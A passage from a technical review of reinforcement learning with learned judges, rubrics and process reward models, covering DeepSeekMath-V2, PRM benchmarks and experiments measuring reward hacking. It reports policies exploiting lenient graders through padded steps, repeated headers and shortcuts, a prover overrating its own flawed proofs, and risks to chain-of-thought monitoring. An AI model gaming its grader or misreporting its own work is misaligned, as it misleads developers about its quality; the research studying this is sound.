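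where $p$ is the probability that the reward model assigns to the first answer being better, and $q$ is the judge's probability with the rubric. If $p$ is 0.7, the penalty is 0 when $q$ is also 0.7, 0.08 when $q$ is 0.5, and 1.03 when $q$ is 0.1. A rubric therefore loses little on close calls and a lot on confident disagreements.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models. One had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The ordinary users' rubric ranked concrete output above accuracy, rewarding it "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. It also rewarded replies that accept the user's premise and sound confident. The experts' rubric rewarded short, direct answers and penalized invented details. A medical assistant trained on the first reward model might learn to agree with a patient who suspects a tumor. In a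 separate test on web pages, the reward model preferred a page with a better layout even though its buttons didn't work.

For the ordinary users, the best rubrics agreed with the reward model on about 76% of new pairs. They therefore miss much of what the reward model responds to, perhaps including the features a policy would exploit. Rubrics trained directly on the users' choices reached only about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues think this is because the reward model smooths out noise in those choices. But if both figures measure agreement with the reward model, as their definition of accuracy suggests, the comparison favors rubrics trained on that model's labels.

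The approach is attractive in practice because a developer could delete an unwanted preference from the rubric and train a policy with the edited version. Sodhi and colleagues haven't yet tested whether such a policy would behave better.

### Proofs: between mathematics and judgement

A written proof has no final answer for a program to check, but mathematicians usually agree on whether it is correct. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used this agreement to train a judge. They collected 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests, had an existing DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions received 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof received 0.

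The judge learned to list the problems in a proof and then predict the expert's score. If the expert gave $s$ and the judge predicted $s'$, its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$. The judge could therefore earn full reward by giving a bad proof the correct low score, even if the errors it listed were made up. To prevent this, the experts also graded the judge's criticisms, and a second judge learned from those grades to check whether a criticism was real and justified the score. The first judge's reward was then multiplied by the second judge's mark.

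The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. But the 0.96 comes from the second judge, whose marks were part of the reward, so it isn't an independent measure.

The policy, or *prover*, had to write a proof and then assess it. If the judge gave the proof $s$, the prover predicted $s'$, and the check on its self-assessment gave $m$, the reward for a correctly formatted answer was

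$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

A correct proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. A worthless proof scores 0 if the prover rates it as perfect, and up to 0.24 if the prover identifies it as worthless and explains why. Shao and colleagues had noticed earlier that when the prover wrote and assessed a proof in one go, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the separate judge could easily find the flaws. The scoring addressed this weakness.

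As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find and expert grading became slower. The team replaced expert grading with many readings of each proof by the judge. Suppose one reading has a 10% chance of catching an error. If the readings are independent, at least one of 64 will catch it 99.9% of the time. But if each reading also has a 5% chance of raising a false objection, 96% of correct proofs will receive at least one. The second judge makes repeated reading useful by filtering out the false objections.

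A proof got a low label if enough readings agreed on that score and their objections survived the check. It got a 1 if no reading found a real problem. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that these labels matched expert judgments well, but give no figure.

The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. At the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human scored 90. Mathematical experts graded the final proofs for both. The paper's comparisons with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems are weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own judge did the scoring.

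Human grading was thus used both to train the two judges and to test the final result. The competition scores also depend on a large search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs, read each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues don't report how the model would have scored with the same search before this training, so the scores can't be compared with R1-Zero's rise on AIME. The scores show that a trained judge can support very strong results without an answer key, but not how much of the improvement came from training against that judge.

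### Can a judge teach a policy that knows as much as it does?

A natural objection to all these methods is that a judge no more capable than the policy can't provide a useful training signal, because the policy already contains any knowledge the judge could apply.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* is a strong counterexample to the simple version of this objection. In each round, Shao and colleagues started the prover from the weights of the judge they had just trained, so the two were the same model at that point. Gunjal and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter policy also improved with a judge of the same size, although that judge had rubrics based on reference answers.

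To improve a policy, a judge only has to pass good answers more often than bad ones. It doesn't need information the policy lacks. If a policy writes a good reply a quarter of the time, training on the judge's scores can make such replies more common. In Constitutional AI, the judge was an ordinary pretrained model that could recognize harmful answers, even though models of the same kind often wrote them.

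A judge can also use more computation than the policy did, which *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls scaling up "supervision compute". Without further training, DeepSeek-GRM's average rose from 67.9% with one random attempt to 70.6% with eight.

These gains are limited, however, because repeated reading catches an error only if a single reading has some chance of catching it. If the judge has learned a false claim about painkillers, all 64 readings will probably accept it, and training will never correct a policy that has learned the same claim. Once the judge can't detect any of the policy's remaining mistakes, good and bad answers get the same scores and learning stops. The objection is therefore right that such training eventually stalls, but wrong that it can't start. Further progress requires giving the judge outside information, such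 as the experts' grades in *DeepSeekMath-V2* or a reference answer.

A judge with too little outside information can also make a policy much worse. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) trained a judge for Indian languages and compared it only with labels from other models, not with the preferences of people who speak those languages. A policy trained against the judge began to wrap short answers in full sentences. On tasks that called for an answer in English, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, often because the policy copied the Indian-language source. Using exact checks for 30% of the training prompts didn't fix the problem.

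### Improving the judge and the policy together

If learning stops when the judge can no longer tell the policy's answers apart, one remedy is to keep training the judge. *DeepSeekMath-V2* alternated between training the judge and training the prover, and in 2026 several teams tried continuing to train the judge on more open-ended tasks.

*EvoLM* (2026) alternates between training a policy and training a model that writes rubrics, while the judge that applies the rubrics stays fixed. After a number of policy updates, it trains the rubric writer on pairs of the policy's latest answers. As the answers improve, the old criteria no longer distinguish between them, so the rubric writer has to produce more specific ones.

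*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) goes further by using a single model with 8 billion parameters to write both the answers and the rubrics, with no reference answers. The fixed judge has only 1.7 billion parameters, so any expertise in the grading has to come mostly from the rubrics. The training is short compared with typical training on mathematics. It has 500 policy updates, each using 64 prompts with eight answers per prompt, for a total of 256,000 scored answers, compared with about 5.3 million for R1-Zero.

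Yang and colleagues warn that when a policy and its evaluator are trained together, they may adapt to each other while performance on independent measures stagnates or falls. The policy's score would keep rising, so the developer would see no sign of trouble.

Two methods try to guard against this. *ARCO* (2026), which trains agents on multi-step tasks, uses only outcome rewards for the first few passes through the data. The rubric model learns from the agent's attempts during these passes, and its scores guide the agent only afterwards. *HarnessRL* (2026) is based on the observation that a rising reward can't show that a rubric change was an improvement. When the system flags a criterion that the policy may be exploiting, it regrades recorded answers with a revised rubric and accepts the revision only if their average score falls. A separate model call decides whether to accept it, so no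 call can approve its own proposal. This check catches only exploits that the system has already flagged.

*J-Zero* probably provides the strongest evidence from 2026 that a judge can improve in such a loop. One model writes tasks, another answers them and a third judges the answers, and all three adapt together. After each round, the researchers tested the judge on RM-Bench, an outside benchmark of whether a judge notices subtle errors and ignores differences in style. Its average accuracy rose in every round, from 92.61% to 93.95%, which removed almost a fifth of its errors. Accuracy on chat, the area closest to judgement tasks, rose by 3.7 points. The judge improved most on the hardest comparisons, which are the ones that matter as training goes on, because a strong policy rarely writes an obviously bad answer.

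The judge was already good when the loop began. Whitehouse and colleagues measured DeepSeek-R1 at 88.6% on the same benchmark, so *J-Zero* doesn't show that a weak judge can reach this level through the loop. RM-Bench also consists of fixed answers that nobody optimized against this judge, and Plesner and colleagues' results show that a judge that does better on such a measure doesn't always train a better policy. *DeepSeekMath-V2* remains the more convincing evidence for joint training as a whole, because human experts graded the policy's final output. Its success may not carry over to the worried patient, though, because doctors themselves may disagree about whether a reply is too alarming, whereas a second judge can check whether a gap in a proof is real.

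## Training experiments that reward reasoning steps

A process reward scores each reasoning step separately, unlike the judge in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, which searched every proof for errors but gave it a single score. Researchers hope step scores will speed up learning and stop policies from reaching right answers through bad arguments. Most of their experiments are in mathematics, where they can measure how much the step scores add by checking final answers exactly.

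### Right answers with faulty reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of step and outcome supervision. The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured *final-answer error*, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and *trace error*, the share of right answers whose reasoning contains a mistake. Human graders estimated trace error by reading the reasoning behind 200 right answers from each model.

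One model learned to imitate solutions written by people, which counts as step supervision because a person supplied every step. Another learned from its own solutions, but only the ones that ended in the right number. Their final-answer error rates were nearly the same, at 22.3% and 23.5%, but their trace error rates, which measure mistakes in the reasoning steps, were 11.4% and 19.8%. For example, the second model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" in a solution that reached the right answer.

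To reward reasoning steps rather than only imitate them, the team also trained a PRM. People marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and the PRM learned from these labels to predict whether the steps so far were correct. During training, the policy generated 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest PRM score and continued from there. It then learned to imitate the finished solutions. For comparison, another policy learned from the whole solutions that scored highest with a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right.

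All the policies in the table were first trained to imitate human solutions. The first column of results gives the error when a policy wrote one answer. For the other two columns, the policy wrote 96 answers and a reward model helped choose among them.

| Further training | Final-answer error, one answer | Final-answer error, best of 96 | Trace error, best of 96 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.1% | 14.8% | 4.4% |
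| On right final answers | 35.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Against the outcome-trained reward model | 31.2% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Against the PRM | 34.4% | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Step rewards did no better than rewards from the outcome-trained reward model on any of these measures, probably because the outcome-trained model had also learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the right-or-wrong labels it was trained on. Noticing a bad step is presumably easier for a model than working out the answer. The result also fits Jia and colleagues' theorem that outcome scores can carry almost as much information as step scores.

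The experiment was a weak test of step rewards, though, because the PRM was trained on so few labels. The trace error rates are also noisy. For the policy trained against the PRM, the rate is 0.5% if both human graders must find a mistake and 7.1% if only one must.

Uesato and colleagues expect step supervision to matter more outside mathematics. A faulty step in a calculation usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also discourages faulty steps. In other domains, bad behavior can improve the measured outcome. A medical assistant trained on patients' satisfaction could learn to tell the woman with the headache that she has nothing to worry about. Scoring its steps could reveal that it never asked about warning signs. But someone must understand the task well enough to judge which steps are good, which is much harder in medicine than in grade-school arithmetic.

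### Choosing answers is not training

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, used far more labels. Paid labelers graded about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from the MATH benchmark. They marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the data they stopped at the first mistake. OpenAI then trained a process reward model (PRM) based on GPT-4 to predict the labels.

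To score a whole solution, the team multiplied the PRM's estimates that each step was correct. A solution with five steps, each 95% likely to be correct, scores 0.77. If one of those estimates falls to 10%, the score drops to 0.08. The team then sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem and picked the highest-scoring one, which had the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems.

The PRM chose correct solutions more often than an outcome-trained reward model or a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, it got 72.9% of questions right when choosing from 100 answers to each, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for the majority vote.

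The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with small models. They trained small reward models on the same solutions, with either step labels or outcome labels, and used the large PRM in place of human labelers. Step labels produced better reward models with every amount of data. This was still true when the large PRM also supplied the outcome labels, so that solutions with right answers but bad reasoning no longer counted as correct. The advantage was small when there were few step labels, which may explain why the DeepMind team saw so little difference.

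However, Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning. They tested the PRM only as a way to choose among answers from a fixed model. Because that model was never trained on the PRM's rewards, it could produce answers that exploited the PRM's mistakes only by chance. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, including those that exploit such mistakes, so a PRM that chooses answers well may still be a poor source of rewards. The 78.2% came from choosing among more than a thousand sampled answers per problem, and the model that wrote them did not improve.

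Even these human labels depended on an answer key. The labelers saw the correct final answer, which helped them resolve misunderstandings. The team also used the key to choose which solutions to send them. It preferred wrong solutions that the current PRM rated highly, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In the experiments with small models, this kind of selection made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient. For the reply to the worried patient, there is no final answer to show the doctors and no automatic way to find convincing replies that are wrong.

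### Step labels without people

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) scores reasoning steps without human labelers. The method cuts a solution off after a given step, has a language model finish it several times, and estimates the step's quality as the share of continuations that reach the right answer.

Suppose 6 of 8 continuations from step 2 of a solution reach the right answer, but only 1 of 8 from step 3 does. The estimated chance of success drops from 75% to 12.5%, so step 3 probably contains a mistake. Labeling a ten-step solution this way takes 80 continuations.

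The estimate measures whether a step is useful to a particular model, which can differ from whether the step is correct. A wrong step may look good because the model corrects the mistake later. If each continuation from a wrong step has a 5% chance of recovering, at least one of eight will recover about a third of the time, and a rule that accepts a step after a single success will accept the wrong step that often. The same rule would also accept step 3 in the example. On hard problems, a correct step may look wrong. If it leads to the right answer in only 10% of continuations, all eight will fail 43% of the time.

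*Math-Shepherd* reports that its automatic labels correlate strongly with human ones and help both in choosing answers and in reinforcement learning. But it produces the labels by comparing every continuation with a known answer, so the step scores depend on the same answer key as an outcome reward would. A reply to the patient has no answer key, so a judge would have to grade the continuations, and the step labels would contain the judge's errors as well as sampling errors.

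A formal system can supply step labels without this kind of sampling. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, the formal language for mathematics, to obtain labels for the steps of proofs written in ordinary language. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, used puzzles and planning problems, such as stacking blocks or delivering goods. A planning program works out the shortest solution and grades each possible move:

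| Move | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Breaks the rules | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Forces the plan to return to an earlier position | 0.5 |
| Allowed, but not part of a shortest plan | 0.75 |
| Part of a shortest plan | 1 |

This produced about a million labeled steps from nearly 15,000 problems. Adding these to the human labels and the *Math-Shepherd* data improved PRMs on mathematics and other kinds of reasoning. The labels are exact because the program can compute the consequences of every move. A program can't compute the effect of a sentence in a letter to a frightened patient, so the method could help with judgement tasks only if what a PRM learns from puzzles carries over.

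### DeepSeek's objections

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the team tried PRMs early in the project and gave them up. As *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes the report, DeepSeek had three reasons:

1. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a single step.
2. It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
3. A trained PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and developers need a separate pipeline to retrain it.

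Steps are probably harder to define and assess in tasks that call for judgement. "Most headaches are harmless" can be a good sentence in a reply, but it is dangerous if the reply doesn't go on to list the warning signs. Even in technical subjects, a process reward model (PRM) could mark a failed approach as an error although trying and dropping it helped the model find the answer.

DeepSeek's account is important because the company had used process rewards in *DeepSeekMath* and had good reason to want them to work. But it describes one team's experience with the PRMs of 2024, and "inevitably" is a strong word to base on an early attempt. Later methods address different parts of the account.

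### Graders trained only on outcomes

PRIME, which Cui and colleagues published in 2025, needs no step labels, which makes the process reward model (PRM) easier to retrain. The PRM is a second language model, trained on whether final answers are right. PRIME derives step scores from the probability this model assigns to each word. A word scores well if the trained model assigns it a higher probability than the original model did. Training on mathematics already produces right-or-wrong labels for the policy's newest answers, so PRIME can keep training the PRM on them.

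ProcessBench tests whether such a grader can find the first wrong step in a solution to a mathematics problem, or report that there is none. The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the grader's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. A grader that finds the first mistake in 60% of faulty solutions and reports no mistakes in 90% of correct ones scores 72, while one that never reports a mistake scores 0.

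The problems in ProcessBench range from grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) to olympiad level (OmniMath). According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), the ProcessBench team found that existing process reward models mostly failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. Language models that were simply told to criticize each step did better.

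*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compared many graders on the benchmark. The last column shows the average over the benchmark's four sets of problems.

| Grader | Source of its training labels | GSM8K | OmniMath | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *Math-Shepherd* data | Continuations | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
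| EurusPRM, first stage (PRIME) | Outcomes | 54.7 | 17.5 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OpenAI's step labels | People | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, no grader training | None | 52.1 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Continuations and a stronger model | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, no grader training | None | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, trained with TIPS | Outcomes | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
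| o1-mini, no grader training | None | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

A 7-billion-parameter model scored almost twice as high on average when trained on OpenAI's human labels as when trained on automatic ones, which were nearly useless on the hardest problems. PRIME's grader also did poorly. That makes it doubtful that such scores identify which step a policy should change. The grader may still give useful rewards, because a score can favor better solutions on average without showing exactly where the worse ones fail.

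Fan and colleagues' own method, TIPS, produced the strongest trained grader in the comparison. The model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step and then predicts whether the answer is right. The reward is 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO then reinforces everything the model wrote, including the reasoning and the step labels, although nobody checks those labels. Checking the steps carefully helps the model predict the outcome, so training makes careful checking more common. Training needed only 3,200 solutions labelled right or wrong.

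Fan and colleagues also worked out when this should succeed. Write $D$ for whether the answer is right, $Y$ for the true correctness of the steps, $R$ for what the model already knows before it reasons, and $Z$ for the reasoning it writes. They proved that

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ \ge\ H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the information the reasoning contains about the steps. The right side contains the initial uncertainty about the outcome, the uncertainty due to the model's error rate $P_e$, and the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if someone knew which steps were correct.

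Suppose that half of the solutions are right, and that the model can't tell which at first glance but misjudges only 10% of them after reasoning. The first two terms are then 1 bit and 0.47 bits. In mathematics, the correctness of the steps nearly determines whether the answer is right, so the last term is close to 0, and the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. If knowing which steps are correct left half a bit of uncertainty about the answer, that minimum would fall to 0.03 bits.

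The theorem therefore guarantees little for judgement tasks, where a reply can be bad even if every sentence in it is true. It also doesn't guarantee that the step labels the model writes will match its reasoning. When Fan and colleagues trained a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its outcome predictions kept improving while its score on ProcessBench peaked early and then fell. The model had apparently found a shortcut for recognizing wrong answers. In a separate test, a version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct that reasoned before writing labels gained 13.9 points on ProcessBench, while a version that wrote them without reasoning gained 0.7.

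Better error detection also did little to improve the choice of answers. TIPS raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's ProcessBench score by 25 points, but when the model chose one of eight answers to each mathematics problem, its accuracy rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%. A majority vote reached 67.8%, and a perfect chooser would have reached 78.1%. These tests did not measure whether a policy would learn more from this grader than from an exact check.

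### Step rewards when every answer fails

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, trained policies with step rewards and tried to prevent the reward hacking that DeepSeek had warned about. They use a PRM only when every answer to a question is wrong, because the exact check then provides no information. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, every answer was wrong for 45.6% of the questions in the MATH training set, and for 39.9% after a full pass through the data.

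If at least one answer in a group is right and at least one is wrong, VeriGate works exactly like ordinary GRPO. If all are wrong, it gives each step the sum of the PRM's scores from that step to the end:

$$c_j = \sum_{k=j}^{S} r_k$$

It then subtracts the mean of these sums over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose one wrong answer has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another has 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The sums are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1 for the first answer and 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1 for the second. The advantages are +1.70, +0.27 and −1.01 for the first, and +0.74, −0.69 and −1.01 for the second. The policy learns to repeat the good beginning of a wrong answer, and it learns more from the first step that led to a good second step.

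If the scores are all positive, each additional step in this formula adds to the sums of the steps before it, so a long wrong answer can score higher than a short one of equal quality. *DeepSeekMath* avoided this by subtracting the average score from each score before adding them up, so an average step adds nothing to the sum.

Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements over ordinary GRPO of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter one. These figures are averages of relative gains on six benchmarks. Average accuracy rose much less, from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger. On the 2024 AIME, the larger model solved three of 30 problems instead of two (10% instead of 6.67%), and that one extra problem accounts for about 8 of the 12 percentage points in its average improvement.

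The comparison with careless use of a PRM is clearer. When the product of the step scores replaced the exact check, the smaller model scored 14.2% on a set of 500 MATH problems, compared with 39.8% after ordinary GRPO. The larger model scored 61.0%, compared with 61.7%. Using step rewards alone therefore greatly hurt the smaller model but barely changed the larger model's score, so hacking may not be as inevitable as DeepSeek thought.

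Agrawal and colleagues also had a second PRM grade answers to hard problems. The policy trained on step scores alone averaged 0.51 with the PRM used in training but 0.03 with the second. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 with the first and 0.14 with the second. The researchers take this as evidence of better reasoning, and it suggests that VeriGate's policy relied less on the first PRM's peculiarities. But both policies got fewer than 2% of these problems right, and the second PRM, from *Math-Shepherd*, is not very reliable on hard mathematics.

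VeriGate is a plausible way to use an unreliable PRM because the exact check takes over as soon as the policy starts to succeed. Judgement tasks have no exact check. A developer could use a judge to decide whether all the answers have failed, but the policy would then learn from fallible grades throughout training.

### A small model that learned to add steps

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) replaced the trained PRM with a program. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, and the program compared the model's intermediate results with the calculations in the reference solutions. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched, with a penalty if the answer had more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference.

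The policy trained only on this reward answered 63.7% of the test problems correctly. Training only on final answers gave 53.8%. Combining the two rewards gave 61.1% when the step reward had 90% of the weight, 57.4% when it had half, and 49.3% when it had 10%. A very small model seldom solves a problem completely, so it probably benefits from partial credit. The ten-point advantage of step rewards over outcome rewards is the largest in any of these training experiments, but it comes from a single small model.

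However, the paper's results contradict its abstract's claim that step rewards also made the reasoning more valid. On a sample of 45 questions, the reasoning was free of logical flaws in 22% of answers after training on steps, 40% after training on final answers and 56% before any training. The policy trained on steps wrote about six and a half steps too many, sometimes repeating itself or digressing before it returned to the calculation. It earned credit for each matching calculation, whether or not the steps formed a coherent argument.

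Uesato and colleagues had found the opposite, with similar answers but better reasoning. The results may differ because the teams defined a good step differently. The DeepMind labelers judged whether the solution was correct so far, while the program only compared numbers. Rewarding steps improves reasoning only to the extent that each step's score reflects the quality of the reasoning, and developers face the same problem when they score whole answers.

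### Beyond mathematics

PRMs trained on mathematics don't transfer well to other subjects. Pisano and Navigli cite a 2026 study by Molfese and colleagues in which the best ones struggled outside mathematics, particularly with commonsense reasoning. They also describe VersaPRM, a project that used a language model as a judge to label steps in PRM training data for subjects including law and economics. A policy trained on such labels would still be learning from a judge, but from many more judgments.

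None of the methods described here trained a model on step labels from doctors, lawyers or other experts outside mathematics. Cost is one obvious reason. If a doctor took 30 seconds to grade each step, 800,000 labels would take about 6,700 hours, or twice that with two doctors per step. Labels for finished replies are cheaper, and doctors can judge a whole reply more easily than a single step.

Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, took a cheaper approach by applying rubrics to the reasoning. They worked with problems in software, mathematics and chemical engineering. Their method has four steps:

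1. A model reduces each reasoning trace to the steps that affected the final answer, so that abandoned attempts don't count as mistakes.
2. It compares traces that led to wrong answers with the correct solutions, and writes down what went wrong. This produces a rubric of about 250 errors for each subject.
3. A judge reads a new trace and selects the parts of the rubric that are relevant to it.
4. If any listed error applies, the trace scores 0. Otherwise it scores 1.

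The rubrics made the judge up to 11.6% more accurate at recognizing failed reasoning. Policies trained with them became up to 45% more accurate on difficult subjects than policies trained with an ordinary judge. They came close to the results of training with verifiable rewards while using as few as one-fifth as many known answers.

This is encouraging for subjects in which a few questions have answer keys and most don't. The reward is still a single score for the whole trace, so the policy doesn't learn which step to change. More importantly, Weir and colleagues found the errors by studying answers they already knew were wrong. To build such a rubric for replies to worried patients, doctors would first have to identify the bad replies. But they would have to judge hundreds of replies instead of hundreds of thousands of steps, which is a more realistic use of their time.

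Researchers also want to score the individual actions of AI agents, such as searching for a document or changing a file. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so PRMs for agents estimate an action's value from the eventual outcome. The paper proposes having a program check each step against the declared input and output types of the operation it uses. This check takes little compute and is hard to fool, but an action can have the right form and still be a bad choice.

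Fan and colleagues also tested TIPS on agent tasks. Training raised the share of cases in which Qwen3-4B-Thinking found the first bad action from 43.7% to 49.1%. Two other models improved by 2.5 and 4.5 points on average, although one of them got worse on questions that require combining several documents. Fan and colleagues attribute the gap between these gains and the much larger 25-point gain in mathematics to failures that have no single wrong step, such as when an agent leaves out a necessary action or stops before it has enough evidence. Bad medical advice often fails in the same way. If a reply leaves out the question of whether a headache came on suddenly, a grader can check every sentence and find nothing wrong.

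### Grading reasoning that people want to monitor

Many step rewards apply to a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Rewarding this reasoning can make it less informative, because the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well instead of reasoning that shows how it reached its answer. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it keeps automated graders from seeing the chain of thought.

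A developer who follows this practice can still reward the steps of a finished proof, the sentences of a reply or the actions of an agent, but not the reasoning itself. This rules out even the single score that Weir and colleagues' judge gives to a whole trace. The restriction is a real drawback for judgement tasks, because a poor reply to the patient may result from a mistaken assumption that appears only in the reasoning. But anyone looking for that assumption needs the reasoning to remain honest.

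## Experiments in which the policy exploits its grader

In most training experiments, researchers report that a score rose, which doesn't show whether the answers got better. To test this directly, several teams have trained a policy on a proxy reward and given its answers a reference score at regular intervals. If both scores rise, the policy is probably improving, but if only the proxy reward rises, it is probably hacking the reward.

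### The original curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI introduced this design for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges so they could get as many "true" scores as they needed. The large model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from the labels. They then trained a policy on a small model's scores and used the large model to score the policy's answers separately.

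The large model's score rose, peaked and then fell, while the small model's score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the large model's score fitted the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the small reward model. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the gain peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is about 2.7 and returns to zero when $d$ is about 7.4. The theorem in *Chasing the Tail* gives a similar rise and fall for a grader that ranks the best answers in the wrong order.

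In training with rubrics, the training judge's score can also rise while a stronger judge's score peaks and then falls. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions from RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the policy's answers to 1,000 hard HealthBench conversations. The score Sonnet gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave climbed to 72%. In a second run, on science questions, Sonnet's score for the policy fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

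A judge that is too generous by a constant amount can't explain these results, because that would raise the curve without changing its shape. The policy's answers had plainly deteriorated, though Sonnet could still have become less accurate as they changed. Late in training the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every answer to the science questions reached the length limit.

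### A weak judge and a strong one

One response is to train with a better judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions, all with rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the stronger, more expensive GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings identical. The reference score came from a panel of three frontier models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

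The team wanted to know how much of what the policy had just learned was real. Every 25 steps, they therefore looked at the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

The sums run over all criteria for 300 test questions. Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N_t$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited and 0 otherwise, and $J_t$ is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects it. Suppose the reply to the headache patient newly earns 5 points for saying when to seek urgent care and 2 for calm language. If the whole panel finds no advice on urgent care in the reply, the exploitation rate is 5/7, or 71%.

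| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Macro-F1 against medical experts | 0.763 | 0.802 |
| Macro-F1 against science experts | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rises from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rises from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

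With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the two scores stayed close together. This difference would have been hard to predict from the judges' agreement with human experts alone, since their macro-F1 scores differ by just four to six points.

More capable policies still exploited the grader. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini using policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

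Part of this rise in the exploitation rate may be an artefact of how it is measured. A policy's answers vary from one sample to the next, so some criteria gain credit by chance at every check. Once real improvement slows, these chance gains make up a larger share of the newly credited criteria, and a lenient judge credits many of them wrongly. The exploitation rate could then rise even if the policy had learned no new ways to exploit the judge.

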